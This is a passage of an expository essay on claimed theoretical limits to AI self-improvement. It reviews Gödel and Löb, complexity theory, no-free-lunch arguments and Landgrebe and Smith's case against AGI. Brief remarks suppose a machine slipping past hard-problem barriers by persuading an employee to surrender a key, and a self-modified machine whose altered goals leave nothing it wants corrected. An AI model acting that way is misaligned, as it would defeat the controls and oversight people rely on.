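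These conditions rule out very little. If a consistent system can neither prove nor refute a statement, adding either the statement or its negation gives another consistent system. Both successors keep all the old theorems and settle the question, but in opposite ways. For example, one successor to arithmetic adds the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, and another adds the axiom that arithmetic contains a contradiction. The second successor is also consistent, although no one will ever find the contradiction it asserts. Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that several successors may meet the conditions, that nothing in the old system decides between them, and that a successor may bring in new inconsistencies. So they need some further way to choose, and for questions about the world this would presumably be evidence.

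Mathematicians are in a similar position when they consider new axioms for set theory. They judge a candidate axiom by its consequences and by how well it fits with the rest of mathematics, and they sometimes disagree.

The paper contains another supposed limit, based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A machine with fixed rules and a fixed starting point cannot generate information beyond what a short description of the machine already contains, and neither can a finite network of such machines. If human thought is computable, the same limit applies to a group of people sealed off from the world. The limit is also less restrictive than it sounds. All the theorems of elementary arithmetic follow from axioms that fit on a page, so by this measure the subject contains hardly any information, yet mathematicians have worked on it for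 more than two thousand years.

### Limits from logic, physics and practice

Critics have proposed many other limits on self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveys the field and uses a strict definition that requires a system to improve its own ability to improve. A program that buys more memory of the same type doesn't qualify, but one that invents a faster type of memory might. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working system that met this definition.

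The logical limits include the theorems of Gödel, Rice and Löb, which restrict what a machine can prove about itself and its successors. Some critics also accuse researchers of a "bootstrap fallacy", arguing that nothing can deliberately design a system more complex than itself. Yampolskiy treats this as the main open problem. But ability is what matters here, and no theorem shows that a system can't design one more able than itself. AlphaGo Zero's creators, for example, wrote a program that learned to play go far better than they could. Yampolskiy also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain critical size could build only simpler machines, while larger ones could build more complex machines without end.

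Physics limits every computer, whatever software it runs. No signal travels faster than light, and erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But the human brain works far below these limits. It uses about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. It has at most about 10¹⁵ connections, and each passes on roughly one signal a second on average. The gap is a factor of several million, though the comparison is rough because a signal isn't the same as a bit.

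The practical limits are more serious, because they could take effect much sooner. One of them is diminishing returns, which Thorstad also stresses. Yampolskiy illustrates this with a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The faster version uses the same techniques as the slower one, so it finds the same improvements, only sooner. To keep improving, a machine has to discover new techniques.

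A machine could search for better versions of itself by examining every possible program up to some length. This is impossible in practice because there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, and useful programs are usually longer. The alternative is to do research as people do, by designing a replacement and testing it. But a general system can get better at one thing and worse at another, so it may be hard to tell whether the replacement is an improvement. Yampolskiy reports that Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson insist that machines should learn to program themselves by experiment, because proving each change correct would take far too much computation.

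### Changing without proof

People have always improved their methods by experiment. Surgeons adopted anaesthetics decades before anyone could explain how they worked, and governments have adopted constitutions without being able to prove that the next generation would use them well. Some of these changes turned out badly. Nobody concludes from this that human civilisation cannot improve itself, and Löb's theorem gives no more reason to conclude it about machines. A machine that accepted good evidence in place of proof could keep changing itself after the Gödel machine had stopped, but some of its changes would be mistakes.

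A long series of uncertain steps also does not have to end in disaster. Yudkowsky's calculation uses the same risk for every step, but the risk could fall. If the first change has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new version is careful enough to halve the risk of the next change, the risks are 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on. Their total never exceeds 2 per cent, however many changes follow. It is unknown whether a machine could become more careful at that rate, and ordinary tests rarely reveal risks that small.

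Some mistakes also do little harm because they are easy to reverse. A machine could keep a copy of its previous version and restore it if the new one performed worse. This works well for errors that show up as slower code or wrong answers, but less well for a change in the machine's goals, because the new version would judge the results by its new goals and might find nothing to correct.

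## Problems that are solvable but too hard, since 2012

Even a machine that changes itself without waiting for a proof has limited computing time. A problem is intractable if a program can solve it in principle but, in the worst case, every method needs resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem. In 2012, critics used intractability to argue against Chalmers's version of Good's argument. This objection looks more promising than the one from the halting problem, because people badly want to solve many intractable problems, such as planning deliveries, packing containers and working out how molecules behave.

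### Polynomial and exponential growth

Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of names in a list. A method takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It takes exponential time if each increase of one in n multiplies the number of steps, as when a thief opens a lock with n switches by trying all 2ⁿ settings. The difference becomes clear when computers get faster:

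| Steps the method needs | Largest n it can handle in a billion steps | Largest n in a thousand times as many steps |
|---|---|---|
| n² | about 31,600 | 1,000,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 29 | 39 |

Each thousandfold increase in computing power raises the largest n the exponential method can handle by only about ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

In the best-known hard problem, a travelling salesman wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The starting city and the direction of travel don't affect a trip's length, so 20 cities give 19 × 18 × ... × 1 ÷ 2 routes to compare, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that measured a billion routes a second would need almost two years to measure them all. With 30 cities, it would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe.

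Yet programs have found the shortest tour of as many as 85,900 cities, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. A program first finds a good tour by making small changes to a bad one. Then it solves an easier version of the problem, in which the salesman may, for example, travel half of one road and half of another. The best solution to the easier version can't be longer than the shortest real tour, so its length is a minimum for any real tour. The program raises this minimum by adding rules that exclude impossible solutions. If the minimum reaches the length of the tour that the program already has, the program has proved that no shorter tour exists without listing every route. This could still take exponential time for some lists of cities, but many real lists are easier.

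Computer scientists sort such problems into classes. P contains the yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a program can check a "yes" in polynomial time when given the right evidence. For example, it may be hard to find out whether a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres exists, but anyone given such a tour can check it by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The salesman's yes-or-no question is NP-complete. So is satisfiability, the question of whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true.

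Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but almost all experts believe they are. If they were the same, and the algorithms for solving NP problems were fast enough in practice, a program could find any reasonably short mathematical proof about as easily as it can check one.

### McDermott's theorem

Chalmers expects people to create AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, objected that no such method exists unless P = NP. To prove this, McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, had to give "extendible" an exact meaning. According to Muehlhauser and his co-author Anna Salamon, his definition requires each round of improvement to produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, every solvable problem in an NP-complete class up to a size that grows polynomially with the number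 of rounds.

Such a method would make P equal to NP. Given a problem of size n, we could run the method for enough rounds to reach that size and then give the problem to the resulting program. If each round is quick, this procedure solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. So if P and NP are different, no such method exists.

Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P and NP are probably different, but replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't need McDermott's sort of method. They argued that a program only has to outperform humans, who can't solve every NP-complete problem quickly either. Muehlhauser later wrote that he had sent McDermott this reply and that McDermott agreed with it, though Muehlhauser admitted that it left other parts of the paper unanswered.

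One of these doubts was whether any known method would extend far enough. Chalmers answered that he relies on extendible methods only for the step from human-level AI to something slightly better, where a small extension is enough. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. This expectation depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that AI far above the human level is possible, and thinks his case may depend largely on this thesis.

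A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences tested the thesis with a parody. A superteacher would be better than anyone at training teachers, so he could train even better ones, who would train better ones still, in a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the human brain may limit what teaching can do. AI designers aren't limited to one kind of brain, but they could also meet diminishing returns. We would learn almost nothing about the size of those diminishing returns from knowing whether P equals NP, because "design a more intelligent machine" isn't a problem with an exact size n.

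Speed might be enough even if there were no better methods left to find. Chalmers imagines a being that can do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, which makes it tens of billions of times faster than a single genius. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, that speed would raise the largest n the being could handle in a given time by only about 35, so by McDermott's standard it would be hardly any better than a person. But it could finish the work of a large laboratory before its rivals had made any real progress.

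### Ways round a complexity bound

Gwern reconstructs the general argument from complexity as a series of steps and rejects every one. According to the argument, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so no agent can solve them except at small sizes. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others, which brings it only slightly greater rewards, and these have only small effects in the long run.

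The first link fails most often, because a proof of NP-hardness concerns methods that always give an exactly right answer, and there are many ways to manage with less:

- An answer close to the best is often good enough. By 2007, programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length.
- Typical cases may be much easier than the worst ones. Programs for satisfiability handle planning problems with millions of variables, and engineers use them routinely in computer security.
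- A program can toss coins and accept a small risk of error. By repeating the calculation, it can make this risk smaller than the risk of a hardware fault.
- Real data often have features that a general method ignores. Sorting by comparing items takes about n log n steps, but a program can sort numbers of limited length faster by going through their digits.
- People can change the task. A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow lines or tags on the floor, and a car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver.
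- Complexity theory ignores how fast a machine takes each step. Specialised chips and careful programming can make the same method many times faster, and an organisation can also buy more computers.

Modern AI depends on such shortcuts. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with just three units can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Engineers now train networks with billions of adjustable numbers. They use networks far larger than the minimum and stop when the errors are small enough, rather than requiring a perfect fit to arbitrary examples.

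Ramez Naam, an American technology writer, used protein folding as an example of a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially. Yet in 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins very accurately. Part of the explanation may be that the proteins in living things are not a random sample of possible proteins. Evolution has favoured ones that fold quickly, because a protein that folded too slowly would be no use to a cell.

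Naam also argued that intelligence may be too hard to increase. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N², a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The new machine would be 70 per cent as intelligent as its designer. Gwern objects that the machine could instead copy itself, producing an equally intelligent machine with almost no effort.

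Naam's assumption makes more sense as a claim about how long improvement takes. Suppose each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much work as the last, and a machine with twice the intelligence works twice as fast. Then each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, four doublings take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 years and make the machine 16 times as intelligent. A machine that started at the human level would then be far above it, though this growth would not be an explosion. The calculation also assumes a fixed amount of hardware, and Gwern thinks a capable machine would get more. If the work grew exponentially with intelligence instead, progress would become very slow much sooner.

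Gwern's other main objection is that small advantages can decide a contest. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent against him in a single game. If we ignore draws, Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Similarly, an investor who beats the market by 1 per cent a year can become very rich, because the gains compound.

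This helps explain how machines could defeat people without solving much larger problems than people can. It supports Good's argument less, because chess players compete with each other, whereas a machine that designs its successor mostly has to overcome the difficulty of the design. Being slightly ahead of all rivals doesn't make the next discovery easier. Gwern concludes that complexity classes are too general to be much use in judging what people or machines can do, and that anyone who wants to establish a limit must connect computing resources to performance on particular tasks, and then connect that performance to results in the world.

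### No free lunch

A more general theorem seems to count against any machine that is good at everything. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. If each of ten closed boxes may or may not contain a prize, and all 1,024 arrangements are equally likely, then opening three boxes reveals nothing about the other seven, so no order of opening is better than another on average. People call this a "no free lunch" theorem because a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others.

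The French researcher François Chollet, who later devised the first ARC puzzles, appealed to this theorem in his 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, replied that December in a blog post, *Quickies*, which calls the theorem trivial because it shows only that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances. The theorem is irrelevant here because real-world problems have regularities. A hill usually slopes towards its top, and tomorrow's sunrise resembles today's. A method that exploits such regularities can do far better than chance on the problems we meet, and it does worse only on random problems that nobody needs to solve.

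The theorem applies to human brains too, and they are still useful. Aaronson also found Chollet's other arguments weak. Chollet argued, for example, that exceptionally intelligent people don't achieve correspondingly exceptional things, and Aaronson cited von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. He granted that Chollet's essay contained some valuable criticism, but thought it fell far short of what computer scientists require of an impossibility proof. He found Ray Kurzweil's confidence in the opposite view just as unwarranted.

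The same idea matters for machines that learn from examples. Maguire and colleagues show that no finite number of questions can establish which function a black box computes, because there is always another function that gives the same answers to those questions and a different answer to one that wasn't asked. So a learner has to favour some explanations over others before it sees the data, a preference researchers call its inductive bias. If this bias suits the world, the machine can learn a lot from a modest number of examples.

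### A theorem about learning to behave like a human

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, led the most ambitious attempt to use complexity theory to argue against the feasibility of human-level AI. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), written with Guest and other colleagues, accepts that human cognition may be a form of computation but concludes that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is intractable.

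Their argument is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source D. Each example pairs a situation s with something that a person did in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of behaviours that a human might display in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

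Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the size of the situations, and |B_s|/|B| is how often a random guess would be human-like. If there are 100 possible behaviours and 5 of them are human-like, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The extra term ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than the inverse of every polynomial; 1/n³ would do. Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed every time, provided its chance of success isn't negligible in the same sense. If this modest task is intractable, building a convincing artificial human ought to be harder still.

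The proof shows that a fast learner would solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard:

1. Suppose that a program M solves Ingenia's problem quickly, whatever the source of the examples.
2. Take a source of strings of 0s and 1s, each with the label "yes" or "no". Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. We know that one of these is the case, but not which.
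3. Let M learn from this source, and test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this enough times to rule out bad luck.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will sooner or later produce one that clearly beats a coin toss. If none exists, M can't.
5. So M can be used to tell the two cases apart. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so M almost certainly doesn't exist.

Van Rooij and her colleagues infer that today's AI systems are at best decoys, which give psychologists a distorted picture of the mind. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal of language and literature, reported a talk in which she called the attempt to build imitations of human intelligence "Makeism". She recommended using computational models to state and test theories of cognition instead. According to the journal's summary of the theorem, learning a model of human cognition from examples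 is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", which is an important qualification.

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), objecting that D means two different things. When the original paper introduces the problem, D is a source of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any source whose examples a fast program could generate, and M has to cope with every such source. A learner that does well on human behaviour might fail completely on Hirahara's strings, so its existence would not solve Hirahara's problem. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every function that a fast program can compute, which computer scientists had had good reason to believe since the 1980s.

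Guerzhoy shows the error in the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no program can learn to classify those photographs in a reasonable time. But neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter than a certain level, which is easy. Human behaviour is highly structured too. Records of human chess games, for example, contain hardly any illegal moves.

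Another problem is that Ingenia's task is so modest. Suppose the behaviour is writing the next word of an English text, and a person might plausibly have chosen any of 500 words out of 50,000. A random guess is then human-like 1 per cent of the time. About one word in twenty in English is "the", so a program that always writes "the" is human-like at least 5 per cent of the time. It beats chance by a good margin without learning anything meaningful. For this kind of human behaviour, the formal task is easy, and passing it is not evidence of human-like cognition.

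Guerzhoy thinks a proof that avoids these objections would first need an exact definition of "human-like", and would have to allow for inductive bias. Some networks learn well from photographs because their design suits natural images, and nobody has proved that a design suited to human behaviour is impossible. Children presumably start with a helpful bias too, thanks to evolution.

Another possible repair is to look for parts of human behaviour that no program can learn. A person can encrypt a message with a secret key, and a program that sees only the result cannot learn to predict it. But another person couldn't predict it either, so the program would not be falling short of human abilities. People also do long calculations on paper, but a program can learn these much more easily if it sees the intermediate steps as well as the answers.

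Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning from human data will succeed, and he agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. Despite the dispute, psychologists who object to replacing human subjects with chatbots have cited the theorem as a reason to think that AI systems cannot realistically imitate the full range of human cognition.

### Hardness and intelligence

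Keith Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI laboratory, defends complexity theory as a guide to superintelligence in the 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. His argument requires less than a proof of impossibility. Pebblebed, an investment firm, published the essay, which argues against halting or nationalising AI development. Either policy would be bad for AI investors. That is a reason to read the essay with care, but its argument doesn't depend on who publishes it.

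Adams complains that there are no theorems about "intelligence" because nobody has defined the word exactly. Hardness does have an exact definition, and results about it hold for every method, however clever its inventor. A superintelligent machine would face intractable problems just as we do, but he thinks discussions of superintelligence usually assume it has godlike powers of calculation and go straight to whether it could deceive people or seize the power grid. People could also use hard problems to build barriers around the machine, much as cryptographers use them to protect messages, though Adams doesn't claim to know how to do this in general. He wants anyone who proposes drastic measures against AI to support them with something as rigorous as complexity theory.

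He is right that a superintelligence would not be a god, but his theory, though exact, doesn't help much because it is about the wrong quantity. Good's argument compares machines with people, and we can make such comparisons without a theorem, as we do with chess ratings. Chalmers made a similar point when the philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that any human measure of intelligence would be centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson observes that robots wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly to defeat humanity, but would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

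### Ciphers and forecasts

Complexity does set firm limits in cryptography, because cryptographers choose problems for their difficulty. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If the machine became a thousand times faster, the key's owner could restore the original search time by adding ten bits. So a superintelligence probably could not read a well-encrypted message by trying keys, however much hardware it had.

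NP-hardness alone doesn't give this protection, since a cipher needs problems that are hard nearly every time. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of objects that fits in a bag of limited capacity. That problem is NP-complete and is one of Adams's examples. Adi Shamir was able to break the cipher four years later because its keys produced only a special, much easier kind of knapsack problem. Nobody has proved that today's ciphers are free of such weaknesses. A machine much better than people at mathematics might find one, although decades of failed attempts by experts are some evidence that it wouldn't.

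Attackers usually bypass the mathematics. According to Gwern, documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped the private fibre-optic links between Google's data centres and obtained keys by legal orders or theft. A machine that could never guess a key might likewise get past a barrier of hard problems by persuading an employee to hand the key over.

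Prediction is the other area where exponential growth is hard to avoid. A program may need 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁰, to describe exactly the quantum state of 100 particles that each have two possible conditions. Chemists use approximations instead, and Naam notes that the work is still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since the 1950s. Quantum computers may help with some of these calculations. Otherwise, a superintelligent chemist would often have to mix the substances and wait for the results, though it might choose its experiments far better than people do.

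In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days. Even an extremely intelligent machine couldn't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year. But Gwern recalls an idea, usually credited to von Neumann, that we may be able to control a process we can't predict. For example, a machine could keep an area dry that afternoon by building a roof over it.

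## Whether a computer could model a mind, since 2019

The brain may be as hard to forecast as the weather. Since 2019 Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, have argued that this makes human-level AI impossible. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) gives the fullest version of their argument. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and their argument doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem or a theory of tacit skill. They think Dreyfus was right about AI but lacked the mathematics to prove it.

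A reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* wanted the best book-length technical case against an AI catastrophe and chose this book. Simon (2023), a philosopher at the University of Montreal, called the book "formidable" and its main argument original, but rejected the argument.

### The argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a machine that equals or surpasses human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Their argument goes like this:

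1. An AGI would need technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate them, and AGI is impossible.

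Landgrebe and Smith conclude that there will be no AGI, and therefore no singularity. They argue that a machine that set out to design a more intelligent machine would need human help at first, so it would have to persuade people to carry out very complicated plans. They think only an AGI could do this.

They claim this will always be true, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They hold that engineers will never match even a crow's general cognitive performance. In the University at Buffalo's 2022 press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule*, Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. But unlike perpetual motion machines, crows and people exist, and evolution produced both without a mathematical model of either.

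### What counts as complex, and as adequate

A complex system, as Landgrebe and Smith use the term, typically has seven features:

- Its parts and boundaries change over time, and new kinds of part can appear.
- How its parts interact depends on what kind of thing each one is. In a cell, different molecules play different roles, while mass and velocity are enough to work out how billiard balls collide.
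- Several of the basic forces of physics act in it together.
- Averaging over its possible states doesn't tell us where it will go next. (Physicists call such a system non-ergodic.)
- Energy from outside keeps it from settling down.
- Its relation to its surroundings keeps changing.
- It is chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start can become large differences later.

They contrast this with a logic system, such as a simple engineered device, whose behaviour can be predicted from physics and logic. They count a nuclear reactor as a logic system while it is under control and as a complex system once it is out of control.

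A model is adequate, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, if engineers can use it to build something that meets a given set of requirements. It may be inexact, as long as the errors don't matter for those requirements. There is no usable exact formula for the motion of many bodies under gravity, but NASA still steered its DART spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres wide and 7 million miles away. Landgrebe and Smith allow for this by treating the solar system as close enough to a logic system. They also admit exceptions in biology, including some models of infectious diseases and of how antibiotics act.

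These exceptions weaken premise 4. If a model of an epidemic can be good enough for planning vaccinations, a model of some part of human thinking might be good enough for some kinds of intelligent work. To rule this out, one would have to say exactly what the work requires and show that no possible model meets those requirements.

### Two nearly equal numbers

The nearest that Landgrebe and Smith come to a proof, according to Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, is their claim that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". A simple rule called the logistic map shows what they have in mind. Start with a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. Now suppose that someone measures the starting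 number wrongly by one part in a million of the whole range:

| Steps | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The gap roughly doubles at each step, so by step 20 the second sequence is useless as a forecast of the first.

The two sequences are very alike, however, in how often their values fall in each range. For nearly every starting number, about 20 per cent of the values fall below 0.1, about 20 per cent above 0.9, and only about 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who wanted a process that behaves like the first sequence, but doesn't need to match it number for number, could use the second. Sensitivity to starting conditions rules out forecasting one particular history for long, but it doesn't prevent building another system of the same kind.

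Landgrebe and Smith could fairly object that the logistic map has a single rule that never changes, while a brain keeps changing and nobody knows its rules. But the difficulty would then be ignorance of the rules rather than chaos, and research or training might reduce that ignorance. The objection also fits poorly with their later claim that any one of the seven features is enough to make a system complex. By that standard the logistic map is complex, even though a pocket calculator can run it.

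### Coping without a forecast

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs two arguments from the book and an earlier paper. Both are about whether our brains are computers, meaning whether computations in the brain explain human intelligence. He calls the first the coping argument:

1. No computation can adequately model certain complex systems.
2. People cope.
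3. If our brains are computers, people can cope only by adequately modelling some of those systems, namely the ones around them.
4. So our brains are not computers.

Simon accepts premise 1 for the sake of argument but objects that "cope" is ambiguous. If coping means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, then premise 2 is false. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. If coping only means getting by as these people do, then premise 3 is false, because simple rules of thumb are enough for that, and computers can follow them.

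Simon also doubts that complexity could explain our success. A hurricane is complex and chaotic too, but it doesn't last long. An animal has to harness what goes on inside it, and he finds it hard to think of a better way to do that than computation.

In their reply, Landgrebe and Smith agree that Simon has found a flaw in the coping argument, but say that the argument is his, not theirs. One reason they give is that humans, unlike other animals, have no environmental niche, because human intelligence can deal with any subject at any time or place. They also call premise 1 false. This is puzzling, and may be a slip, because the premise closely resembles their own claim that complex systems cannot be modelled mathematically.

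### One brain and brains in general

The second reconstruction, the emulation argument, is closer to the book:

1. No computation can adequately model certain complex systems.
2. The brain is one of them.
3. If no computation can adequately model the brain, no computer can emulate it closely enough.
4. If no computer can emulate the brain closely enough, our brains are not computers.
5. So our brains are not computers.

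Simon grants premise 2 as well, noting some evidence from brain imaging that activity in the cortex may be weakly chaotic. He objects to the phrase "closely enough", which could mean closely enough to copy one person or to produce another mind of the same general kind. Forecasters can't predict more than a few hours ahead which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate hurricanes that behave like real ones. Similarly, a program might never predict all of Simon's hard choices and still be as intelligent as he is. So if emulation means copying one person exactly, premise 4 is false, and if it means producing a mind of the same kind, nobody has established premise 3.

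An artificial network is certainly running a computation, but nobody could build a perfect copy of a particular one either without the exact strengths of its connections. One slightly stronger connection might change a decision and everything that followed.

Simon allows that machine intelligence may always differ noticeably from human intelligence. He compares it to music made on the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler. The SP-1200 could not reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing, and people could hear the difference, but its output was still music.

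Landgrebe and Smith answer that a program isn't a complex system just because its output resembles that of one. This is true, and it matters to whether the program has a mind, but it matters much less for superintelligence. A proof from a simulated mathematician is still a proof, and an engineer could build a machine from a simulated engineer's design.

### Rapaport's two meanings of "cannot"

Rapaport objects to the idea that AI has to copy the brain, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He sees AI as the study of how much of cognition, human or not, is computable. On this view, as in his answer to Sloman, only the results of thinking matter. There is also no generic brain to copy. People differ widely in intelligence, and a machine would only have to get within the human range.

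Rapaport also finds two meanings of "cannot" in Landgrebe and Smith's book. They say they are proving a mathematical impossibility, like the impossibility of solving the halting problem. But their stated reason is often that no "known type" of model or "existing form" of mathematics will do, which supports only the weaker claim that nobody knows how to model the brain now. To rule out new methods, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought that such an advance would never come. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined the calculus, which their descendants invented.

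His third complaint is that the book requires perfection. It says, for instance, that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport would accept cars that have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if some of those accidents were of new kinds. He adds that models must leave things out to be useful, because a mind that took in everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

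Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument doesn't depend on perfection, though Rapaport uses the word in some form 33 times. They say that nobody can model a complex system well enough at any level of exactness, even if the system is a parrot mastering a new situation while looking for food. Their definition of "adequate" supports this reply, since it allows for harmless errors. But then they need to explain which errors would be harmful, and the passage about self-driving cars suggests that they tolerate very few.

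Rapaport had also asked what thinking has to do with turbulence, which the book presents as an especially simple example of a complex system that mathematics cannot model. They answered that the brain's blood vessels are full of turbulence and that its electrical activity has similar features, but blood vessels elsewhere in the body have turbulence too. The answer would help their case only if the details of the flow affected what people think, and engineers already build aircraft that fly through turbulent air without being able to predict every eddy.

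### Deterministic but not computable

Penrose suggested that the brain relies on physical processes that follow exact laws but that no program could simulate. This would also rule out a computer model of the mind, for a different reason. The physicist and science writer Mark Buchanan returned to the suggestion in *Nature Physics* in 2024.

A made-up example shows that the idea is coherent. In it, all possible programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a lamp is on during second n if program n eventually halts and off if it doesn't. The lamp's whole history is fixed from the start, but no program could predict it correctly for every second, because that program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

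The logistic map is hard to forecast because measurements are never exact, whereas a program could not predict the lamp even with perfect information. Anyone who knows that the map starts at exactly 0.3 can use fractions to calculate every later value exactly, although the number of digits roughly doubles at each step.

So Penrose's claim would need different evidence from Landgrebe and Smith's. For Penrose to be right, the brain would have to contain something like the lamp. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary wave equation can have an uncomputable solution even when the starting data are computable, but they had to construct those data specially, and nobody has found a natural process that behaves this way. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) argues that some thought processes, and therefore some physical processes, are not computable.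 But that conclusion depends on an assumption about the soundness of human reasoning, similar to the one that caused the trouble in Penrose's own argument. Penrose looks for such processes in quantum mechanics, which most scientists consider irrelevant to how the brain works, according to Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*.

### Machines that nobody modelled on a brain

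Most of the AI systems that have impressed people since 2016 got their abilities from training, not from a model of the brain, though early ideas about neurons loosely inspired their networks. If training can lead to general intelligence, the second premise of the original argument is false, and the argument fails even if nobody can model a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to show that training cannot lead there. Like Denning and Lewis, they think the methods behind AlphaGo work only in confined settings with complete rules. They argue that nobody could collect a representative sample of conversations to train on, because after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. They are right about the numbers. If each remark could have 1,000 sensible replies, four replies would give a trillion possible conversations, several times the number of stars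 in the Milky Way.

But a learner doesn't need to see every case. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a child who has practised on a few hundred sums can add any of them. Children also learn to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of all possible conversations. The number of possible conversations would be an obstacle only if conversations shared no patterns, and then people couldn't learn to converse either.

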